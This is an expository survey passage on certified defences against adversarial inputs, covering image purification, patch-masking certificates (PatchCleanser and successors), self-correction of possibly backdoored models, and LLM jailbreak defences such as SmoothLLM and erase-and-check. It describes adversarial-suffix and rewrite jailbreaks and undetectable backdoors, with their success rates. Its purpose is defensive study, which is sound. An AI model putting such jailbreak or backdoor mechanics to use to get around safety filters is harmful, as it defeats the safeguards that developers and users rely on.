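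The best-supported estimate in the 2025 literature of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 46% against an attacker who does not know its random draws, and about 17% against one who does. Both figures are upper bounds, and even the 46% is well below the 65.24% of the adversarially trained network that DiffPure at first appeared to beat.

The 2026 figures are harder to compare. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of 4/255, using full gradients through a shorter process. Nie and colleagues reported between 40.93% and 44.39% at that budget, depending on the classifier, but used approximate gradients. The newer figure comes from the defence's own designers, and the attacker averaged over 20 random draws without knowing which one the defence would use. Hoang and colleagues consider a purifier effective only if it withstands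 both this kind of attack and the deterministic one. Their purifier fixes its random numbers in advance, so an attacker who knows them gains nothing from averaging.

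## Masking out an adversarial patch

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses one small region of the image, usually a square, and may set its pixels to any values but cannot change the rest. The attacks in the purification experiments instead change every pixel slightly. Someone can carry out a patch attack by printing a pattern and sticking it on a road sign, without access to the computer that reads the sign. A 32 × 32 patch covers only 2% of a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, but if it turns black pixels white, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 55. The ℓ2 certificates obtained by adding noise have radii of at most about 3 on such pictures.

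*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends any base classifier against patches, and its guarantee has a short proof. T makes many copies of the input, each with one or two square regions blanked out. F labels the copies, and a fixed rule turns these labels into one answer.

### Covering every position of the patch

The defender does not know where the patch is, so for every allowed patch, at least one mask in the set must cover the whole patch. One mask can cover the patch in several positions. For example, if an image is a row of six pixels and the patch covers two neighbouring ones, masks over pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 are enough. The first mask hides only half of a patch on pixels 3 and 4, but the second hides all of it.

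If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, they must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide for one of them to cover a patch of width p wherever it lies. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, with six masks in each direction, the formula of Xiang and colleagues gives s = 33 and a mask width of 64. At each of the patch's 37,249 possible positions, at least one of these 36 masks covers it completely, and each mask hides about 8% of the image. With only nine masks, each would have to hide about 18%.

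### Two rounds of masking

In the first round, F labels the 36 copies that have one mask each. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it takes the most common label as the majority and examines each mask that led to a different label.

In the second round, the defence keeps one of these dissenting masks in place and adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask. If F's prediction never changes, the defence returns it. If it changes for any of them, the defence rejects the dissenting mask and tries the next. If the defence rejects every dissenting mask, it returns the majority label.

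Suppose a patch in the corner of a stop sign makes F output "speed limit". In the first round, 34 copies get this label. The copy whose mask hides the whole patch gets "stop", and a copy whose mask hides half the patch gets "give way". When the defence adds the mask that hides the whole patch to the "give way" copy, the label changes to "stop", so the defence rejects "give way". The "stop" copy contains no attacked pixels. If F still labels it "stop" under every second mask, the defence returns "stop", although a simple vote would have returned "speed limit".

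### Two-mask correctness

Let x be a clean image with label y. F has two-mask correctness on x if it outputs y for every pair of masks from the set applied to x. The pairs include each mask with itself, so F must also output y under every single mask. Xiang and colleagues prove that if F has this property and each allowed patch fits entirely under at least one mask, the defence returns y for every patched version x′ of x.

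Let m be a mask that hides the whole patch. Since x and x′ differ only inside the patch, they become identical once m covers it. Three facts follow:

- With m alone, x′ gets the label y.
- With any first mask and m as the second, x′ gets the label y.
- With m as the first mask and any second mask, x′ gets the label y.

The algorithm can end in three ways, and the answer is right in each:

1. **All first-round labels agree.** One of them is y, by the first fact, so they are all y.
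2. **A dissenting label survives every second mask.** One of those second masks is m, which gives y by the second fact. The surviving label is therefore y.
3. **The defence rejects every dissenting mask and returns the majority label.** If the majority label were wrong, m would be a dissenting mask, because its label is y. By the third fact, y would survive every second mask, and the defence would have returned it instead of rejecting m. The majority label is therefore y.

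The proof uses neither the content of the patch nor the internal structure of F.

### Why the location matters and the size of the change does not

Blanking a pixel erases any change to it, however large. The defender needs a manageable list of places where the change could be, and the 36 masks provide one. If the attacker could change any 1,024 pixels instead of a 32 × 32 square, there would be far too many possible sets to list, and a few masks could not cover them all without hiding the picture. If the attacker changes every pixel by a single grey level, removing the attack would require masking the whole image. PatchCleanser gives no guarantee against either attack.

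A version of class separation also applies to patches, and it explains why the certificate uses two masks. Suppose images A and B belong to different classes and differ only inside two patch-sized squares. An attacker can copy the first square of B into A, or the second square of A into B. Both attacks produce the same picture, so no defence can be right for both images. Two-mask correctness rules out this case, because masking both squares would make the images identical and F could not give them different labels. But the masks are larger than the patch, so the condition is stronger than this argument requires.

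### The cost of a certificate

With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs of a mask with itself. To certify one image, the defender must therefore run F on 666 masked copies, and F must be correct on all of them.

Classifying an image usually takes less work. If the first-round labels all match, 36 runs are enough, and each mask whose label differs from the majority adds at most 35 more. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture with 36 masks on a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network. A smaller set of larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

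*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that many patch defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network. Its defence reduces this by masking the network's internal features instead of the image. The first layers compute each feature from a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. If the features come from adjoining 16-pixel blocks, a 32-pixel patch touches at most three blocks across and three down. The defence runs the first layers once and repeats only the later ones for different masks. The fastest version runs at nearly the speed of an undefended network but certifies fewer images than PatchCleanser.

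### An input whose clean version is unknown

A PatchCleanser certificate applies to a clean image with a known label, so the defender can compute it for a test set. In deployment, the defender receives an image that may already contain a patch, and has neither the clean version nor the label. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the prediction for individual images in this situation.

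Like a certified radius, the same check run on the received image z can still show that an attack did not change the answer, but not that the answer is right. If F gives one label to all 666 masked copies of z, then by the theorem the defence returns this label for every image that differs from z only within one patch, including the clean version.

However, successful attacks on F rarely leave an image that passes. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider a check that requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked input. They prove that if the clean image passes and a patch changes F's answer, the patched image fails, because the mask over the patch restores the original answer, which differs from F's answer on the unmasked input. The theorem above needs only the masked copies to agree with each other, but a successful patch will usually fail this weaker check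 too. It will usually still fool F when a mask hides some distant corner, and that copy will then disagree with the one whose mask covers the patch. A failed check may therefore mean that the input contains a patch, or only that the image is hard to recognise under masks.

MRCert uses more masks so that it can certify attacked inputs. An image one patch away from an attacked input may differ from the clean original in two patches, so two masks are not enough. When an input fails the two-mask check, the defence looks for a mask whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and issues a certificate if the label also stays the same under any three. Guaranteeing in advance that attacked versions of an image will receive certificates requires F to classify the clean image correctly under every choice of four masks. With 36 masks and repeats allowed, there are 82,251 such choices.

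Zhou and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet inputs attacked with patches 16 pixels wide. The guarantee assumes that every input is either clean or a clean image with one patch, but the defence cannot check whether the image it receives meets this assumption.

### When an assumption fails

**The patch is larger than expected.** In the example with 64-pixel masks, the first two masks in a row cover pixels 1–64 and 34–97. A patch 40 pixels wide can lie on pixels 30–69, which neither mask covers completely. Every masked copy then contains attacked pixels, so the proof's first fact no longer holds. Overestimating the patch size is safe, but larger masks make certificates rarer.

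A set of square masks may fail to cover a long, thin patch. Xiang and colleagues show that six mask shapes are enough to cover any rectangular patch that takes up at most 1% of an ImageNet image. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all such rectangles, compared with 68.2% against square patches of the same area.

A single mask generally cannot hide two patches in different places. To defend against two, the defender must treat every pair of masks as one mask, so certification involves up to four masks at once. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each and 63.2% for one patch of 2%. A defence built for two patches has no guarantee against three.

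**F can misclassify an image covered by two masks.** If the object is small, the masks may hide it completely, leaving F without the information it needs to classify it. The image then gets no certificate, even if no attack on it would succeed. In the 64-pixel example, each mask has four times the area of the patch, so the two masks can hide much more than the attacker can change.

### Certified accuracy and training on masked images

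In 2021, the vision transformer with PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures, compared with 84.8% without a defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the picture. The best earlier defence in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 26.0% and correctly classified only 54.6% of clean pictures, because it restricted the design of the network. For a patch covering a quarter of the picture, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 20.5%.

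Defences that only detect patches can certify more images. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which must return the right label, from certified detection, which may raise a warning instead. An earlier detection method certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images when Xiang and colleagues tested it against a patch covering 2% of the image. An attacker can make such a system raise a warning on every image, which is a problem if no person is available to take over.

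The gap between 83.9% and 62.1% consists largely of pictures that F recognises, but not under every pair of masks. Training can narrow it without changing the proof, which applies to any F. PatchCleanser already used networks trained on pictures with random regions blanked out. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained with the mask that raised the network's loss most, plus the second mask that raised it most with the first in place. Choosing masks this way takes 71 runs of the network, instead of the 666 needed to try every pair. Certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 3% patch rose from 58.1% to 62.3%.

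Traffic signs benefit far more, because a small symbol in the centre often determines the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German signs from 43 classes. For a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image, the masks are 9 × 9. A small, normally trained network misclassified about 3% of images with a mask at the border, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate, because 30, 50 and 80 signs look alike when a mask hides the digits.

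They then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. The table gives results for 2,000 test images and patches covering 2.4% of the image.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under patches, undefended | Accuracy under patches, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
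| Small network, masked | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Without masked training, the defence slightly reduces accuracy under attack, because the network misclassifies so many masked signs. The attack placed each patch at a random position and optimised it against the undefended network, so it was not adaptive. For the ResNet-50 with masked training, accuracy under the worst patch therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7% on these images. Masked training cannot help where the masks hide every feature that distinguishes two signs.

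### A claim to need only one round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the second round of masking and reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its masks overlap so that at least k of them hide any given patch, with k = 6 in this experiment. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

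The paper's theorems about the mask set prove that enough masks hide the patch, but not that the returned label is correct. Suppose F returns "stop" for the six masks that hide the patch and for a seventh that hides most of it, and "speed limit" for all the others. No label appears exactly six times, so the defence returns "speed limit". This can happen even if F is right on every masked copy of the clean image. The 75.5% therefore cannot count as a certified accuracy without a further argument. The saving in time is also doubtful, because for a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks used in the experiment, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masked copies, more than PatchCleanser's 666.

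### Several labels for one image

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) applies PatchCleanser to classifiers that must report all the objects in an image, such as a dog, a bicycle and several people in a street scene. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and runs PatchCleanser on each. If the certificate holds for "dog", no allowed patch can change the answer about the dog. Counting the certified answers gives lower bounds on precision, the share of reported objects that are present, and on recall, the share of present objects that the classifier reports.

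Treating the classes separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose none of the three objects has a certificate, but a patch can hide the dog or the bicycle only from the bottom left corner, and the people only from the top. A single patch cannot be in both places, so the attacker can suppress at most two of the three answers, and the guaranteed recall rises from 0 to 1/3. The defender computes this bound by recording the patch positions at which each class is vulnerable and finding the position where the most classes fail.

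Jacob and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes. On clean images, the undefended network scored 91.1% and the defended network 85.3%. Against a patch covering about 2% of the picture, certified average precision was 41.8% with each class treated separately and 44.9% with the argument about positions. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, the defended network scored 92.6% on clean images and had a certified average precision of 56.0%. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap on MS-COCO to small objects, which the masks can easily hide.

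## Correcting a model by querying random points

The guarantees so far assume a limit on how much an attacker can change an input, set by a norm or by the size of a patch. Another kind allows any input but relies on structure in the true labels. It addresses a model that is right on most inputs but wrong on a few that an attacker may know. If a rule links the true values at different inputs, the defender can query the model at random inputs and use its outputs to work out the answer at a suspicious one.

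A function is random self-reducible if one can quickly compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs. The idea dates from the 1980s. For a program P that should compute a linear function, *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) gives the corrector P(x + r) − P(r), where r is a fresh random input.

### A linear function modulo 7

Let the true function be f(x) = 3x modulo 7, so f(5) = 15 − 14 = 1. The model h agrees with f everywhere except at 5, where it returns 4. To find the value at 5, the defender draws r from 0 to 6 and computes h(5 + r) − h(r), with all arithmetic modulo 7.

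| r | h(5 + r) | h(r) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (wrong) | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 (wrong) | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Five of the seven values of r give the right answer. The other two fail because one of the queries lands on 5.

This works because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) for every linear function f. If r is uniformly random, so is x + r, whatever x is. If the model is wrong on a fraction η of all inputs, the computed difference is therefore wrong with probability at most 2η. When η is below 1/4, each draw is right more than half the time, so a majority vote over enough draws is very likely to give the right answer. In the example, 101 draws reduce the chance of a wrong majority to below 1 in 10,000.

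The attacker may choose x and may know every error of h, but must not know the draw of r, as with other random defences. The model must also be a fixed function, because a remote service that stored earlier queries could adapt its answers to them.

As in the earlier proofs, the attack must leave the true label unchanged. If an attacker changes the input from 5 to 6, the corrector returns 4, which is the correct output for 6.

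### Polynomials and random lines

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, describes the extension to polynomials in several variables over a finite field. Let f have total degree d, and let x be the input of interest. The defender draws a random direction b and queries the model at the d + 1 points x + b, x + 2b, …, x + (d + 1)b. On the line x + tb, f is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so its values at d + 1 points determine it, including its value at t = 0, which is f(x).

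For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ modulo 7, which has degree 2, and let x = (2, 3), where f is 6. If b = (1, 4), the three points are (3, 0), (4, 4) and (5, 1), with values 0, 2 and 5. For any polynomial p of degree at most 2,

p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3),

so the result is 0 − 6 + 5 = −1, which is 6 modulo 7.

Each query is uniformly random on its own, although together they lie on a line. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs, all d + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3, and the line then gives the right value. A vote over several lines makes errors rare. For d = 2, the model can be wrong on up to one input in nine, or up to 5 of the 49 pairs in the example. Higher degrees need more queries per line, so they tolerate fewer errors.

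### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden set of inputs on which the model's trainer deliberately made it fail. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024; presented at STOC 2025) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector. The seller could build it so that a secret change in how someone abbreviates their address makes any fraudulent filing pass. The detector would still be accurate on ordinary filings.

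A defender may be unable to detect a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can backdoor any classifier in such a way that no efficient query-based test can detect the backdoor. For one simple type of model, which feeds randomly generated features into a linear classifier, even a defender who sees all the weights cannot detect it. Adding one secret vector to any input activates this backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements this construction in working code, approximating one of the sampling steps.

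Some backdoors are less well hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. A defender with full access to the model can learn to recognise the trigger by rerunning the attacker's training procedure, but must first obtain as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used.

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the search altogether. They treat a backdoor as any adversarial choice among the models that are accurate enough on average. Their mitigator queries the supplied model as a black box and must meet two conditions:

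- Its output is accurate on average.
- Its output has nearly the same distribution whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied, and this distribution depends only on the true data.

Swapping a clean model for a backdoored one therefore has almost no effect on the result, and the defender doesn't need to know which one they received. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. The defender does have to check the model's average accuracy, but can do so with random labelled examples. The procedure must also use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could discard the supplied one.

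Randomized smoothing does not meet this standard. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout a small region around one target input, so that every noisy copy of that input gets the wrong label and smoothing would certify the wrong answer as stable. In high dimensions such a region can be a negligible share of all inputs, so the model's average accuracy hardly changes and random queries from the whole input space almost never land there.

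### Cleaning the whole model

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish global from local mitigators. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, which the user then runs as usual. A local mitigator receives one input and returns only the answer for that input. Only the local type is a test-time defence as earlier sections use the term.

Their global theorem covers inputs that are strings of n signs, each 1 or −1, with all strings equally likely. Every function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of the signs. For instance, the majority of three signs is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. A function is τ-heavy if each of its non-zero weights is at least τ in absolute value, so the majority function is ½-heavy. The true labels may be noisy, but the supplied model and some τ-heavy function must each predict them with an average squared error of at most ε₀, where ε₀ is at most (τ/6)².

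The mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the model to find all products with large weights. Because the model and the τ-heavy function are both close to the labels, their weights differ by at most 2√ε₀, which is at most τ/3. A product with weight at least τ in the τ-heavy function therefore has weight at least 2τ/3 in the model, and one with weight zero has weight at most τ/3. A threshold between τ/3 and 2τ/3 gives the same list of products whatever the attacker did. The mitigator takes only this list from the model and estimates the products' weights from trusted labelled examples.

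This class includes decision trees of limited depth and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. For trees of depth log₂ n, mitigation takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that learning such functions from random examples alone takes longer. However, the theorem requires a very accurate model, with an error rate of at most (τ/12)² for two-valued labels. With 1,024 input signs and trees of depth ten, τ is 1/512, so the model may be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. Confirming this with 95% confidence would require testing the model on about 113 million labelled examples and finding no errors.

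The requirement appears stricter than necessary for two-valued labels. If the model and the true function each disagree with the labels on a fraction ε₀ of inputs, they disagree with each other on at most 2ε₀ of inputs, so each weight changes by at most 4ε₀. The list would then stay the same for any error rate up to τ/12, or about one in 6,000 here.

### Correcting one answer over the real numbers

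The local theorems cover functions of n real numbers, with inputs that must be uniformly distributed over a known convex set inside the unit ball. The finite-field method fails here because x + r may fall outside the set, and its distribution depends on x, so the attacker could steer the queries towards the model's errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x. They draw the first uniformly from the whole set, then extend the line from x through that point until it meets the boundary, at distance t from x. They draw the second on the same line at distance r from x, with probability density nrⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ, which makes it uniform over the set as well. Drawing r uniformly would not do this, because most of the volume in high dimensions lies far from the centre. In 100 dimensions, the region within half a ball's radius of its centre holds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's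 volume.

For a linear function, with or without a constant term, two values on the line determine the value at x, but the calculation magnifies errors in those values by a factor proportional to n. For example, if n = 100, x is the centre of the ball, and the two points lie at distances 0.99 and 0.98, then the value at x is 99 times the value at 0.98 minus 98 times the value at 0.99. If the model is off by 0.001 in opposite directions at the two points, the result is off by 0.197. The mitigator takes the median over many lines so that a few wildly wrong answers do no harm.

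The table lists the guarantees. Larger values of the parameter s make failure less likely, and δ is the error the user accepts in the result.

| True labels | How accurate the model must be | Queries | Labelled examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a linear function | Within δ/20n on 99% of inputs | At most 640s | None | Within δ of the linear function at every input |
| Linear plus small symmetric random noise | Within δ/n on 90% of inputs | 2s | s | Within (1/n + ln s/s^(1/4))·δ, with no average bias |
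| Close to a polynomial of degree d | Within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | s(d + 1) | None | Within δ of the polynomial at every input |

In the first and third rows, the true labels must be as close to the linear function or polynomial as the model is to the labels. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the first row requires the model to be within 0.00005 of the true label on 99% of inputs. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within ±δ.

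The method in the second theorem removes this bias by comparing the model's answers with true labels at random inputs and subtracting the systematic error that an attacker could have introduced. However, the proof's constants are so large that, at the error level in the table, its bound on the failure probability drops below 1 only when s exceeds about 10¹⁷. The bound is therefore informative only in the limit.

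The polynomial theorem requires far greater precision. For n = 100, d = 2 and δ = 0.1, the model must be within about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the labels on 97.5% of inputs. No method that has to recover the true polynomial can avoid this growth entirely. For even d, Goldwasser and colleagues compare the constant 0 with the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2), where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. With n = 100 and d = 2, the polynomial is below 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball but equals 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 is nearly right for both functions, so its answers cannot show whether the true value at the centre is 0 or 1.

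### How far images and text are from these conditions

A uniformly random image looks like static and has no true label. A model's accuracy on photographs doesn't show how it will classify static. The defender could query random photographs instead, but nobody knows a rule that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of others. The last layer of a network is often linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, but the defender can't rely on those features because the untrusted trainer built the earlier layers too.

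Even if image labels were linear or quadratic in the pixels, the required precision would be a problem. For a CIFAR-10 image and δ = 0.1, the model would have to be within about 0.0000016 of the labels in the linear case and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the quadratic case, but 32-bit floating-point numbers have only about seven significant digits.

Correcting a model by querying random points requires some structure in the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the labels are completely random, querying the model is no more useful than collecting labelled examples, because the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other. They leave open whether broader families of functions, common in real data, have suitable rules. Alam and Saalmann also leave open whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful way.

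*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents a system that discovers such rules automatically, including one for the sigmoid, a function used inside many neural networks. That rule could help correct a faulty implementation of the sigmoid, but it does not provide a rule for the labels a whole network should produce. Goldwasser and colleagues report no experiments and call their results preliminary evidence. Nobody appears to have tested their mitigators on a backdoored image or text classifier.

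## Perturbing prompts to stop jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. One common kind appends an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking characters found by automated search, to a request the model would otherwise refuse. The perturbation budgets used for images fit this attack badly because the suffix can be longer than the request and the attacker doesn't care whether anyone notices it.

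*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends against jailbreaks by making N copies of the prompt and randomly changing a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. If more than half are, the defence returns one of those answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

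The judge makes a vote possible by labelling each answer "jailbroken" or "not jailbroken". Without these labels there would rarely be a most common answer, because two answers from a language model rarely match word for word. The model followed by the judge is therefore a base classifier F whose inputs are prompts, and SmoothLLM takes a majority vote over randomly perturbed copies of the prompt, as in smoothing with Gaussian noise.

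### From one copy to a majority

The proof rests on an assumption about the attack. A suffix that jailbreaks the model is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix change. The first step is to find the probability α that a single copy is safe. Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and the defence swaps M characters at random positions. The probability that exactly i of these positions lie in the suffix is

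C(s, i)·C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding this up over every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for swaps that happen to put the same character back.

Take a prompt of six characters, four of them in the suffix, with M = 3 and k = 2. There are 20 ways to choose three positions. Twelve of them hit two suffix characters and four hit three, so α = 16/20 = 0.8. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) in place of C(s, i), which would give 0.35 here.)

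The second step treats the copies as independent coin flips. A tie counts as safe, so the defence succeeds if at least half the copies are safe. The probability of this is

Σ C(N, t)·α^t·(1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N.

With ten copies and α = 0.8, at least five are safe with probability 0.994. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for one copy, so it does harm when α is below one half.

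| Probability that one copy is safe | 2 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.994 | above 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.943 |
| 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.367 | 0.098 |

At α = 0.4, ten copies do worse than one, and with fifty copies the attack is very likely to succeed. Two copies do better than one only because a tie counts as safe.

Whether α is above or below one half can depend on the share of characters changed. In one of Robey and colleagues' experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If k is 8, swapping 10% of the characters gives an α of about 0.78, and the defence succeeds with probability 0.99 using ten copies. Swapping 5% changes only eight characters, all of which would have to be in the suffix, so α is below 0.01.

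### An assumption about the attack

The SmoothLLM theorem assumes that an attack fails once at least k characters of its suffix are changed, and computes how often the defence's random changes reach that number. It therefore does not cover every attack of a given size, as a Gaussian smoothing certificate does. Defenders can estimate k only by altering suffixes from known attacks. A new attack may have a much larger k, or none at all if it works through its meaning instead of an exact string. Defenders also cannot check the assumption on an incoming prompt, because nothing marks where a suffix begins.

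The proof also makes two assumptions beyond k-instability. The definition of k-instability keeps the request fixed and changes only the suffix, but SmoothLLM changes characters in both, so the proof must assume that the attack responds in the same way when the request is damaged too. The proof also assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. A defender with such a judge could simply run the model once and withhold any answer the judge flags. In practice, judges do make mistakes. Robey and colleagues report that when they changed many characters, the model often replied that the prompt was a jumble of unrelated words, and several common judges count this reply as a jailbreak.

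A gradient-based suffix search succeeded on 98% of prompts for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, two open models from 2023. SmoothLLM lowered both rates to below 1% when it used swaps and more than six copies of the prompt. It was less effective against an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request persuasively, roughly halving that attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The changes also hurt ordinary use, lowering Llama 2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% of characters changed and 20 copies.

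To recover some of this loss, Robey and colleagues tried a variant in which the vote is "jailbroken" only if every copy jailbreaks the model. Otherwise, the variant returns the model's answer to the original prompt. As described, this would undo the defence, because when the changes break an attack in any copy, the variant returns the model's answer to the intact attack. They report similar robustness for the variant, so their implementation presumably differs from the description.

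The SmoothLLM paper tested an adaptive attack by optimising suffixes against a smoothed, differentiable stand-in for the defence, then using them on SmoothLLM itself. They were no stronger than suffixes made for the undefended model. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the attack may have failed because the stand-in poorly approximated the real defence.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

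Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability directly by changing more and more characters in suffixes that other researchers' attack methods had produced. Attack success fell roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero, so no k made the strict assumption true. They replace it with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, given that at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. (Here ε is a probability, not a perturbation budget.) The bound on a single copy becomes

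α ≥ (1 − ε)·P(at least k of the changed positions lie in the suffix).

The second step stays the same. In the six-character example, ε = 0.05 lowers α from 0.8 to 0.76, and ten copies then succeed with probability at least 0.984 instead of 0.994.

To estimate k and ε, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a curve a·e^(−bi) + c to the attack's success rate after i changes. For the suffix search on Llama 2 with swaps, the fit is 0.292·e^(−0.376i) + 0.013. A defender who accepts ε = 0.05 solves for i, gets 5.49 and rounds up to k = 6. The constant c is a floor, so no number of changes justifies an ε below 0.013 here. The attack that rewrites requests has a higher floor and a slower decline, so the defender needs a larger k or a larger ε.

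They then consider a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. The defence changes 24 of the prompt's characters, and the bound gives α of at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% guarantee, although their formula gives 99.5% with two.

The fitted curve averages over many suffixes, while the theorem concerns a single one. A 5% success rate could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the random changes, and then a vote stops nearly all of them. Or it could mean that one suffix in twenty survives every time, and then adding more copies can't bring the success rate below 5%. An attacker who can find the robust suffixes will use only those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the perturbed copies, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. They advise defenders to refit the curve for each model and attack.

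### Erasing the added text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence that needs no assumption about how fragile an attack is. It puts a safety filter, which labels text harmful or safe, in front of the language model. To guard against suffixes, the defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then without its last token (a word or part of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

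If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request, so the defence rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful. This guarantee holds whatever the added tokens are and however the attacker chose them. PatchCleanser's masks work in a similar way, since one of them always hides the whole patch. Erase-and-check doesn't need a vote, because it guards only against harmful prompts passing as safe, and an attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful.

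The guarantee requires a limit on the length of the added text and a filter that classifies the clean prompt correctly. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on clean harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task. Without the erasing step, an attack with 12 added tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

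A filter that labelled every prompt harmful would also have a certified accuracy of 100%, so certified accuracy means little without the accuracy on safe prompts. Each erased version of a prompt is another chance for a false alarm. When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter still accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT's training data included fragments of safe prompts, which probably helped.

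The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. Suppose the received prompt has 30 tokens and d is 20.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 1.05 billion |

For scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt with d = 2 and 28 seconds with d = 6. Checking a random 30% of the erased versions caught over 90% of attacked prompts in the suffix tests, but the certificate no longer holds. No version of the guarantee covers an attacker who rewrites the request itself, because erasing tokens would not recover the original.

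### Measuring the vote instead of assuming fragility

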